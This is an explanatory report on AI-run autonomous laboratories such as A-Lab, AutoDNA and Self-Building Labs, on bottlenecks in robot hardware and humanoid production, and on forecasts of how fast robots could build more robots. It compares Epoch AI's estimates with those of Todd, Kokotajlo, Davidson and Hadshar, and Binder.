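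The dispute was mainly about interpretation and confirmation. A laboratory usually identifies a powder by comparing its X-ray pattern with those of known and predicted crystals. If a known compound and a predicted one have similar patterns, software searching for the predicted one can misidentify the known compound as a discovery. The robots may still have mixed and heated everything correctly, and the misidentification would not change the number of samples per day.

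The A-Lab still relies on people at night. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the robots often can't recover, so the system alerts a graduate student. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

### AI agents in biology laboratories

More recent projects have given language models control of longer and more varied experiments. OpenAI and Ginkgo used GPT-5 to try to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery taken from living cells. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes six rounds in which the model designed a batch of experiments, Ginkgo's robots ran them, and the model received the results.

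Che, Thavarajah and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the system cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the best earlier recipe and raised protein output per litre by 27%. The higher output alone would have cut the cost per gram by only 21%, so each litre of the mixture must also have become about 24% cheaper. The team optimised the recipe for one fluorescent protein, and the gain could differ for others.

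An automated laboratory using GPT-5 tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. AllMind's *Will self-driving ‘robot labs’ replace biologists?* reports over 30,000 in six months, and says an earlier human campaign tested 1,231 combinations in four months. Depending on which account is right, the automated laboratory ran about 16 or 58 times as many tests per month as the human campaign.

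The gain in useful results was much smaller. The human campaign had made the process at least six times cheaper, while GPT-5 started from that improved recipe and made it 1.7 times cheaper again, using more than 24 times as many tests. This fits the general pattern that progress gets harder as a technology improves. Because the starting points differed, a fair acceleration factor would require a second team to begin with the same recipe as GPT-5 and aim for the same cost. People still had to deal with mistakes in the designs, including one that called for a negative amount of water. Software checked the designs before the robots ran them, but such checks can catch only errors their programmers anticipated.

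Google's VERID system checks more of the physical set-up. Its digital twin, a continually updated computer model of the laboratory, records the position of the robot arm, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. Before sending a command, VERID checks for problems such as a collision or an attempt to draw liquid from an empty well.

*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes how VERID searched for molecules that recognise myoglobin, a protein found in muscle. The system identified what seemed to be a better molecule, but control experiments showed that it didn't recognise myoglobin. The system then changed its design rules and got better results in the next round. Without the controls, it would have spent that round improving a false lead. Google calls VERID a research prototype, and scientists still review the molecules, check the plans and supervise the robot. The article doesn't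 give the size of the improvement or compare VERID with a human team.

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, handles longer procedures. Its AI agents search the literature, choose reagents, write control code and analyse the results. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent turned each instrument's manual into a short list of commands with plain-language descriptions. For a machine that heats and cools samples, for example, the list had two commands, one to set the temperature and one to start. With these lists, the agents wrote code that ran on the machines instead of vague outlines of programs, and they noticed a missing step without which the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells.

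AutoDNA also improved a method for building DNA one letter at a time. Over five rounds of changes, the success rate per letter rose from 93% to about 98%, close to the best results experts had reported. A separate check on an eight-letter sequence gave 97.7%. At that rate, about 83% of eight-letter strands would be free of errors, but only 10% of 100-letter strands, so small gains per letter matter a lot for long strands.

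Scheduling produced the largest measured speed-up, without faster robot arms. AutoDNA's agents combined similar procedures so that a multichannel pipette could fill a row of tubes in one movement. A set of experiments that took nearly 24 hours when the same machines ran the procedures one after another then took under seven, a speed-up of 3.6 times. The equivalent figure in the version published in *Nature* in November 2026 is 3.2, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026).

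江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, reports that in its longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital information in DNA and read it back correctly after 11,382 hardware operations. If any mistake ruined the run, a machine would need a failure rate below about one in 16,000 operations to finish a run of this length half the time. The demonstration doesn't show that AutoDNA is this reliable, because people sometimes helped. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. All the demonstrations used DNA or RNA, not living cells or animals.

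| System | What it was compared with | Measured gain | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Best earlier recipe | 40% lower cost per gram | Handling impossible designs |
| VERID | Its own previous round | Improvement of unstated size | Reviewing molecules and plans, supervising the robot |
| AutoDNA | Same machines, one procedure at a time | 3.2 to 3.6 times as fast | Preparing reagents, restocking, some repairs and interpretation |

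None of these gains is an acceleration factor, and they are too different to rank the three systems by. Commercial laboratories provide even less to compare. Lila Sciences' *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit* describes a similar loop, in which AI proposes molecules or materials and automated facilities test them, but reports no measured speed-up.

### Self-Building Labs

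All these laboratories need skilled people to connect instruments and write software before the first experiment, and often again when the research question changes. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026), from a group based mainly at the University of Toronto, describes a system that automates part of this work. The group gave GPT-6 Astra a scientific goal, photographs of a laboratory, and access to the instruments' controls. The system identified what the laboratory couldn't yet do and tried to add it.

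The AI began by building a digital twin of the laboratory. For each instrument, it looked for an existing 3D model or built one from photographs and manuals, including moving parts such as doors. A camera on the robot's wrist then photographed the real laboratory from several angles, and the AI adjusted the positions in the twin until its views matched the photographs.

The AI planned the robot's movements in the twin and, with a person's approval, tried them on the real robot. Moving a plate across the room often worked straight away. Gripping the plate or sliding it into a slot required millimetre precision, so the robot had to try, feel for contact, shift sideways and try again. Working out each movement this way was too slow for routine chemistry, so once a procedure worked, the AI saved it as an ordinary program that could run without the language model. The AI took over again only if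 something unexpected happened.

In the main physical test, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under light. It wrote 236 commands for a liquid-handling robot, which filled a 96-well plate with 48 recipes, two wells for each. An arm on a rail then moved the plate to a sealing machine and on to an instrument that kept it at 60 °C and measured the glow for eight hours. The brightest wells had the highest pH tested, and the glow in the best well was still increasing at the end, so better conditions might lie outside the range tested. The test showed that the new set-up worked, but because it was one pass through a fixed set of recipes, it did not show that the system could find good recipes faster than a chemist.

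In another test, the robot learned to load samples into a chromatography instrument, which separates a mixture so that a laboratory can measure its parts. The instrument was designed for human hands. The robot had to release a spring-loaded lock, pull out a drawer and place a plate in a holder with an error of less than a millimetre.

The group also tried the system on RoboChem-Flex, an existing laboratory that runs reactions in thin tubes under a lamp. In about 90 minutes, the AI built a digital twin and a model of the 28 channels that liquid could flow through. In 12 new trials lasting five to ten minutes each, it predicted when the liquid would arrive with an error of less than 1.4 seconds. It then ran ten reactions, seven of which were suitable for comparison.

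The system also made a simple part for its own laboratory. A device for stirring and illuminating samples had no holder for its vials, so the AI designed and printed one. A robot arm took the holder off the printer, fitted it into the device and pressed it down. The holder then kept a vial steady during a minute of stirring. This plastic part is far simpler than a motor or a reducer.

The most ambitious demonstrations were only simulated. They included a search through 10,000 arrangements of equipment in a sealed box, a wheeled robot carrying samples between workstations, and a robot taking a lift to another floor.

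People chose the scientific goals, approved the plans and supervised the physical trials. For the quantum dots, they also mixed the stock solutions and pipetted them into the plate the robot worked from. On RoboChem-Flex, an operator had to help work out how far to lower a needle, because the cameras couldn't show it. Sometimes the AI agents disagreed and kept repeating the same exchange until a person stepped in.

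If a system like this cut the time to adapt the laboratory in the earlier example from 30 days to three, each new project would take 13 days instead of 40. The laboratory would then be 4.6 times as fast as working by hand, even with no improvement in the choice of experiments. But Bai and colleagues didn't time engineers doing the same work, so the real saving is unknown. They plan to measure whether saved skills reduce the effort for later tasks. Until then, the evidence is the range of things the system set up, which is impressive for a general language model not built for laboratory work.

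### Which hardware limits these laboratories

Better batteries would have made almost no difference to these results, since the arms in the physical tests of Self-Building Labs stood at benches or ran on a rail. Faster arms would often add little too, because another step takes most of the time, as in the Berkeley battery laboratory. The quantum-dot plate, for example, spent eight hours in the measuring instrument, so a second instrument would let the laboratory process up to twice as many plates.

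The slow steps are different in other fields. *Scalable Arrayed T‐cell CRISPR Screening in Autologous Tumor Co‐cultures* describes a largely manual method that switches off about 80 genes per run, one at a time, in immune cells. The main limits were moving the plates and measuring the cells at the end, so robots and faster instruments would both help. For filtration membranes, *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems* notes that it is difficult to make the same membrane twice and that performance tests can take far longer than a single measurement. Faster plate handling would do little to solve either problem.

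Sensors matter most where they let a robot do something new or notice a failure. In the Toronto laboratory, the robot could do fine insertion only after it could measure force and torque, because the cameras and the digital twin weren't accurate enough. Some instruments also failed without sending an error message, so the AI couldn't tell whether a step had worked. A cheap sensor that confirms that a door has closed or a liquid has arrived could prevent more wasted experiments than a faster motor. Precise measurements also reduce the number of experiments needed. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, random measurement errors made the search much longer when only a small part of the range had good conditions.

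Laboratories can avoid some of the need for dexterity by changing the instruments. The A-Lab team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it. A start command sent over a cable would have made the finger unnecessary, and a motorised drawer would have avoided the Toronto robot's difficulty with the chromatography instrument. These changes use ordinary motors and software, so they depend more on what manufacturers choose to sell than on progress in actuators.

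The need for repairs is harder to eliminate through better design. If a rack jams at one in the morning and nobody clears it until nine, the laboratory loses a third of the day, which is more than most improvements in arm speed could recover. A student watching by camera can restart a program remotely, but someone has to be there to clean up spilled powder or fix a broken gripper. More durable grippers, and robots that can clean up after one another, would therefore be very useful to a laboratory that runs all night.

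The laboratories in this section mostly mix powders and liquids, but robots also need better mechanical parts. In the review by Adesiji and colleagues, the closest example of a laboratory that improves such parts is BEAR, a system that searched for tougher mechanical structures. It found better structures with 18 times fewer experiments than a systematic search of 600 designs, each tested three times. A similar laboratory could search for stronger gear teeth, because testing when a tooth breaks under load is quick, unlike a ten-year wear test.

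## How fast robot production can grow

If robots could do most manual work as well as people and for less money, companies would want millions of them and would have to wait for factories to build them. Denain and Rivière (2026) examined this case for the research group Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They assume that money is no obstacle and that ordinary managers, engineers and factory workers run the expansion. They mostly leave out robots that build more robots, which would matter once many capable robots were at work.

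### Output in 2025 and 2026

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable of these. Doubling output is easier from a few thousand robots than from half a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. If the trends continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids and 24 million quadrupeds in 2031. Denain and Rivière find the quadruped figure plausible and the humanoid figure much more speculative. Quadrupeds already do inspection and security work, and Chinese makers sell basic ones for about $1,600, over 90% less than Boston Dynamics charges.

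If humanoid output doubled every six months, as in Epoch's trend, it would quadruple from 16,000 in 2025 to 64,000 in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same 2025 figure as Epoch, so the firm's later counts are a fair comparison. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter. Another 16,000 in the fourth quarter would bring the year's total to 54,000, which is 3.4 times the 2025 figure. That would be a doubling about every seven months, slightly slower than Epoch's trend.

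Research firms' estimates of humanoid robot shipments differ. TechNode (2026) reports 19,100 for the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, cites nearly 25,000 for the same period from the research firm IDC. These sources put growth over the year at 3.7-fold and 5.3-fold respectively, compared with fourfold in Epoch's trend.

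Few of these robots do the kind of work that would create huge demand. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that over 60% of shipments in the first half went to entertainment, research and producing training data. Factories received 13% and warehouses 5%, about 4,000 robots in total. Theme parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

### Earlier surges in demand

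Denain and Rivière looked at wars to estimate how fast output could grow if demand suddenly soared. The table shows the factor by which annual output multiplied each year, before and after the surge in demand.

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
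| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the surge in demand raised the yearly growth multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. They apply that factor to robots in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027. By then, humanoid output has reached 200,000 a year and its doubling time has lengthened to nine months, or 2.5-fold growth a year. The surge would raise this to 3.5- to 5.5-fold, giving roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

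The starting point looks reasonable. Humanoid output was running at 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026, and doubling every nine months would bring it to about 230,000 a year at the end of 2027. The growth afterwards is more doubtful, because the top of the range requires faster growth than any of the six products achieved. If humanoid output grew at the rates of the Second World War, from 1.91-fold for Soviet tanks to 4.65-fold for rubber, it would reach between 1.4 and 20 million a year.

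These cases might be too optimistic for robots, because wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks. But a robot that can replace a worker could be worth far more to investors than a wartime contract, so they would have a strong reason to fix shortages quickly.

### Building the factories

Most robots are made in factories, which take time to build and equip. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière think that six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint, although ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing factory is faster. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles.

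Denain and Rivière estimate how much factory space humanoids need using RoboFab, the American factory where Agility Robotics builds Digit. It covers about 6,500 square metres and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. If it reached 60% of that target, it would make nearly one humanoid per square metre each year, about the same as the number of cars a car factory makes per square metre. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would require around ten square kilometres of factory, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000. Those numbers are small compared with the workforces of the world's construction and car industries.

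However, RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, at most a twelfth of the assumed output. The car industry's record makes the higher density believable, but no humanoid factory has demonstrated it yet.

### The scarcest parts

A factory also needs parts. For each part, Denain and Rivière calculated the largest number of humanoids that existing production could supply:

ceiling = world output of the part per year ÷ number of parts in each robot

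As humanoid production grew, precision reducers would run out first, followed by torque sensors and high-resolution encoders at 1.25 million humanoids a year, planetary roller screws at 1.5 million, and servo motors at about 4.5 million. Factories make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Small motion sensors, bearings, wiring and batteries are also abundant.

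| Reducer | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Ceiling on humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

A ceiling of 500,000 is about ten times the likely output for 2026. Reaching it would require every reducer to go to humanoids, but other machines need them too. If each of the 570,000 robotic arms produced in a year contained three cycloidal reducers, for example, the arms would use 1.7 million of the 2 million available. The rest would be enough for only about 70,000 humanoids of this design.

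The calculation is for a fairly basic humanoid with simple hands. Denain and Rivière say that dexterous hands could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. They say Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, although the patent analyses that Pei cites suggest 25 per arm, or 50 for both arms. If 50 finger joints each needed a strain-wave reducer, a humanoid would use 62 reducers instead of 12, and today's output would be enough for about 190,000 robots a year. Even that figure could be too high, because finger reducers are much smaller than the usual ones and existing factories may not be able to make them.

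A company that can't get enough of these reducers could build robots with simpler hands. Warehouses and light manufacturing, where demand will probably rise first, don't need full dexterity.

Making more reducers is difficult but doesn't require an invention. The investment firm a16z says most machine shops can't achieve the necessary precision, and specialised Japanese and German companies have long dominated production. But Denain and Rivière point out that the tolerances are micrometres, not the nanometres of chip making, and that reducers can be made without a clean room. Chinese manufacturers are already expanding and accept lower profits. On current plans, output should at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030.

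Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged, output could plausibly grow tenfold to thirtyfold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Even if all of that growth happened in the three years after the surge, output would multiply by 2.2 to 3.1 each year, a rate similar to that of American fighter aircraft production during World War II.

### Forecasts for the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the limits on factories and parts to forecast the yearly rate of robot production at the end of 2030, three years after the surge in demand. Companies would spend much of the first year building capacity, leaving only about two years of full-speed growth.

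| Robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Near or beyond the likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

Drone production can grow faster at first because small workshops can assemble drones. Ukraine's drone industry began in such workshops and now makes over 2 million a year.

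Humanoids and quadrupeds would compete for the same parts. The ceilings imply that a quadruped uses four planetary reducers, so making 10 million humanoids and 15 million quadrupeds in the same year would take 120 million reducers, 40 times today's output. The top of Epoch's range is a thirtyfold increase, so the world probably couldn't reach the upper end of both plausible ranges at once without changing the robots' designs.

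Market forecasts are lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts just over 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, and Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China alone, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). These firms predict how many robots customers will buy, whereas Epoch estimates how many robots factories could build if demand were unlimited. If reducer output quadruples by 2030 as planned, there will be more than enough reducers for the shipments these firms forecast.

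Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million humanoids, the upper end of Epoch's plausible range, would equal well under 1% of their number. They could still matter a great deal if companies sent them to the places with the worst labour shortages, including reducer factories.

### Dependence on China

Chinese companies made about 85% of the world's humanoids in 2025, according to a Barclays report that Fortune (2026) cites. For the first half of 2026, estimates of China's share range from 78% in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) to over 97%. Some of the difference may come from whether a count covers robots sold in China or robots made by Chinese companies.

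Chinese factories benefit from their location as well as their size. Reducer makers, robot makers and customers often work in the same industrial districts, so they can test a changed part and order the next version quickly. New factories there also take six to nine months to build, so most of the fast growth in Epoch's forecasts would probably happen in China.

Motors also depend on China. The strongest permanent magnets contain rare-earth metals, and China makes roughly 90% of these magnets. In April 2025 the Chinese government began requiring export licences for some of the metals and magnets, and Elon Musk said this had affected production of Optimus. If China stopped exporting magnets and reducers during a surge in demand, Western companies would have to build their own supply first, and a new factory in the West takes at least two years. They could also use weaker magnets, but their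 motors would be heavier.

### Todd's billion robots a year

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks the world could be making a billion robots a year in under five years. That rate is at least 100 times higher than Epoch's plausible range. Todd bases it on car production. Factories make about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. If a robot weighs 80 kg and converted car factories are half as efficient at making robots, they could make about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

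Todd expects demand to be high enough because costs would fall with scale. If each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, a thousandfold increase lowers it from about $100,000 per robot to $10,000. If a robot at that price worked around the clock for three years, its hardware would cost about $0.40 an hour.

Todd and Epoch disagree mainly because Todd measures production in kilograms, while Epoch counts parts. A billion humanoids with six planetary reducers each would need 6 billion reducers, 2,000 times today's output. Reaching that in five years would require output to grow 4.6-fold every year, as fast as American synthetic rubber production grew in wartime, but from a much larger base. Batteries are abundant at Epoch's scale but would also run short at this one, since a billion robots at 2.3 kWh each would need slightly more than the 2 billion kWh that the world's factories now produce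 each year. Todd does warn that some input, such as a particular sensor, could become a bottleneck, and asks readers who know manufacturing whether the conversion is feasible.

The difference in time span explains less of the gap between the forecasts. Epoch's covers three years and Todd's covers five, but two more years of growth at the rate of wartime fighter plane production would raise Epoch's figure from 5–10 million to only 40–80 million.

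Some of the car industry has begun converting to robot production. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that Tesla is converting a car plant in Fremont, California, to make Optimus, and that the German car-parts maker Schaeffler is investing €400 million in humanoids. Converting parts suppliers may matter more than converting assembly plants, because assembly plants can't make robots without parts such as reducers.

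Todd expects a much slower expansion without car factories. If production started at 10,000 robots and doubled every year, it would take about 17 years to reach a billion. Starting from the 50,000 or so likely in 2026, it would take a little over 14. Lee, in conversation with Cotra, similarly expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype with human abilities and 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. He gives the example of Waymo, which needs years to expand even though its self-driving technology works, because building factories and getting regulators' approval take time.

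### What superintelligent management could change

Todd's five-year figure doesn't depend on help from advanced AI. He guesses that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could make the expansion two to ten times as fast as anything in history. In a reply to Todd, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, guessed that production could reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, with better robots than today's. Without AI help, he thought it would take about five years, with production growing tenfold each year. Todd answered that wartime production hadn't quite managed that. The fastest growth in Epoch's table is less than half as fast.

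Kokotajlo's first reason is that a superintelligence would need far less practical experience to learn how to run a factory. Given two decades of records from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics, it might take a week to plan how to refit existing factories to make a million robots a year. Carrying out the plan might take six months.

The second reason is that some organisations already move much faster than others. Kokotajlo estimates that SpaceX has progressed about five times as fast as Blue Origin, although both build rockets in the same physical world. Physical bottlenecks therefore can't fully explain how long such projects take, and a superintelligence might outperform SpaceX by at least as much as SpaceX outperforms Blue Origin. Todd agreed that another fivefold speed-up was plausible.

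These are good reasons to think that Epoch's forecasts would be too low if superintelligence arrived, since Denain and Rivière deliberately left it out. They are weaker reasons to expect a billion robots within a year. Better planning would avoid failed designs, idle machines and badly timed orders, and a rocket company can work five times as fast without huge growth in its suppliers. But a 2,000-fold rise in reducer output also needs many more machines to cut and grind gears, and the companies that make those machines would have to expand first.

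A superintelligence would probably do better to redesign the robots to need fewer precision reducers. Car factories already make planetary gears in huge numbers for automatic gearboxes. These gears are too coarse or too heavy for many robot joints, but an AI might design a robot that has similar gears and uses cameras to correct its movements. Kokotajlo's timetable depends heavily on whether such shortcuts exist, and nobody has tested one at scale.

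### Shortages and missing technologies

Reducers are scarce because companies have built only enough machines to meet existing demand. Engineers know how to make reducers, so when buyers offer more money, suppliers can order more machines and train more workers. Output rises after a delay, which can last years. Chemists knew how to make synthetic rubber before World War II, but the United States still needed four years and massive government funding to build an industry from almost nothing.

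No one has demonstrated an affordable dexterous hand that survives years of factory work, so building more factories would only produce more hands that wear out. More funding and AI could speed up the research, but neither can guarantee a result by a particular date. Epoch's three years begin only once capable robots exist and demand surges, so any wait for a missing technology must be added to them.

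Turning a prototype into a product is a problem somewhere between a shortage and a missing technology. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, had built 20,000 robots by September 2026. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company describes building a prototype, designing a product for mass production, and setting up supply chains, quality control and maintenance as separate challenges. Investment helps with all of these, but engineers often discover faults only after production starts.

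Companies can sometimes make up for a missing technology by using more parts, but this can create a shortage of those parts. If no robot hand lasts for years, for example, they can replace hands regularly. At the ratings Pei collected, a hand in busy warehouse work would last one or two months, so each robot would need six to 12 pairs a year. With 50 finger reducers per pair, one robot would use 300 to 600 small reducers a year, compared with 22 in the whole of Epoch's basic humanoid. A hand that lasted ten times as long would save at least 270 reducers per robot each year, which makes research on durability one of the most direct ways for better components to speed up robot production.

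## How fast robots could build more robots

Epoch's forecasts assume that people run the robot factories. If robots could do this work too, they could build more of themselves and set off an industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar made rough estimates of how long the first doubling of the robot workforce would take and how quickly later doublings would follow.

### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical output to rise before robots can do much of the work. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone's camera and telling each person what to do next. They guess that this could double each worker's output, that better management could triple each firm's, and that office workers moving to manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together these would raise output about tenfold, but only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently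 people can work. The guess about management looks optimistic because it comes from comparing average firms with the best ones, which have some advantages that AI managers couldn't copy, such as a good location.

In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers. A network of factories makes parts, the machines that make those parts, and more factories, but no single robot copies itself.

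In the third stage, nanotechnology, tiny machines would build things atom by atom. The idea that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks comes from comparisons with animals, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But these animals can't build things like power stations, and nobody knows how to make tiny machines that could.

### The first doubling

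The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's equipment and plenty of AI to run it, a doubling would take a year or less. Their estimate starts from American manufacturers, which in 2022 produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of buildings and machines they owned. If all of that value took the form of new buildings and machines, manufacturers would double their stock of buildings and machines in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times as fast.

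They also calculated how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched a very productive person's output per hour could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also estimates a payback time of under six months, and points out that robots could multiply faster than this if outside investors paid for them.

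But paying for a robot is easier than doubling the industry that makes it. A factory might spread its construction cost over ten years of robots. If the number of factories had to double in one year, that year's robots would have to cover the whole cost, so each would carry ten times as much of it. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years to allow for this and for the expense of building quickly. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay might be half the cost of a robot. They trust this method less than the comparison of factories with their output, and elsewhere in the same appendix they put the first doubling at "a few years".

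### How quickly growth could accelerate

If better technology made robots half as expensive to build, the same workforce could build twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar used experience curves from other industries to estimate how soon that would happen.

| Industry | Doublings of production that halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 |
| Robots (estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest) | 1 |
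| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| The economy as a whole | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |

ARK Invest doesn't publish the data behind its figure. The figures for chips, agriculture and the whole economy come from Bloom and colleagues, who measured how much more research, rather than production, it takes to improve a technology. Lithium-ion cells took about three doublings to halve in price, and Davidson and Hadshar think one to five is likely for robots.

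Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the robot stock, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months.

| Robots, compared with the start | Time since the start | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 0 | 12 months |
| 8 times | 3 years | 6 months |
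| 64 times | 4.5 years | 3 months |
| 512 times | 5.25 years | 6 weeks |
| 4,096 times | 5.6 years | 3 weeks |

The total time never exceeds six years, however many doublings follow. That limit would be two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling of the stock, and ten years if it doubled after every five doublings.

If this rule held indefinitely, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so it must stop holding at some point. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion robots that each used as little power as a human body. That is about 30 doublings from the 100,000 humanoids they start with. By then, the doubling time would be less than nine hours under the three-doubling rule and about 0.03 seconds under the one-doubling rule. No factory could copy itself in 0.03 seconds, so other limits would have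 to slow growth long before energy ran out.

Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one of these could be any equipment that gets cheaper more slowly than robots do. One of their readers suggests another, the energy that a solar-powered factory needs to copy itself. If a solar panel took six months to generate the energy used to make it, a factory that ran only on such panels couldn't double in days.

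In another comment, a reader argues that a superintelligence would learn more from each doubling than people do, which would speed up the series. But in the industries in the table, a doubling usually took years, so engineers had time to see how their products wore out. If robots doubled every few weeks, even a superintelligence would have little time to see how the latest design aged.

### Binder's input-output method

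A robot factory needs steel, electricity, machine tools and buildings, and the industries that supply these need the same things. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates how fast all these industries could grow together if machines did all the work and production methods stayed the same.

The method, input-output analysis, goes back to the economist Wassily Leontief in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. For an automated economy, the calculation has four steps:

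1. List what each industry buys from every other industry to produce a dollar's worth of goods.
2. Add the buildings and equipment that each industry needs, and how quickly they wear out.
3. Replace the workers with robots and computing, which become two extra industries.
4. Find the mix of industries that grows fastest when all spare output goes into new buildings and equipment.

Suppose an economy has only two industries, machine factories and steelworks. Making one machine a year takes one machine and a tonne of steel, and making a tonne of steel a year takes one machine. To make 100 machines a year, the economy needs 100 machines in its factories and 100 in its steelworks. It therefore adds 100 machines a year to a stock of 200, which is growth of 50%. If a better design halved the number of machines the factories needed, the same output would take a stock of 150, and growth would be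 67%. Doubling the factories' productivity would raise the growth rate by only a third, because the steelworks would need as many machines as before.

With hundreds of industries, the same calculation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + rBx

- x is the list of every industry's yearly output.
- A contains the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output.
- D contains the goods that replace worn-out equipment.
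- B contains the buildings and equipment that each industry needs per dollar of output.
- r is the growth rate of the whole economy. The doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by r.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible r. Binder did this for 398 American industries, using government data from 2017. The central estimate assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that a $425,000 share of a data centre can do the thinking of about 130 workers. The table gives the doubling time in years.

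| Use of existing equipment | Robots and computing free | Central costs | Costs ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Full capacity during existing shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Less detailed data for 16 industrial economies, including the United States, give an average of 1.3 years with free labour. Germany is the slowest, at 1.8 years.

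These rates are far above today's because people now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would also be pointless today without workers to staff them, but in an automated economy, factories could make robots to do that work.

The estimate becomes slower as Binder adds obstacles. The next table assumes that plants run day and night.

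| Obstacle added | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need twice as much equipment | 1.0 years |
| New equipment arrives after a month, new buildings after six months | 1.2 years |
| People consume nearly half of the output available for growth | 2.2 years |

### Starting from today's economy

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. In that mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% in America now, and construction makes up nearly 20%, compared with under 5%.

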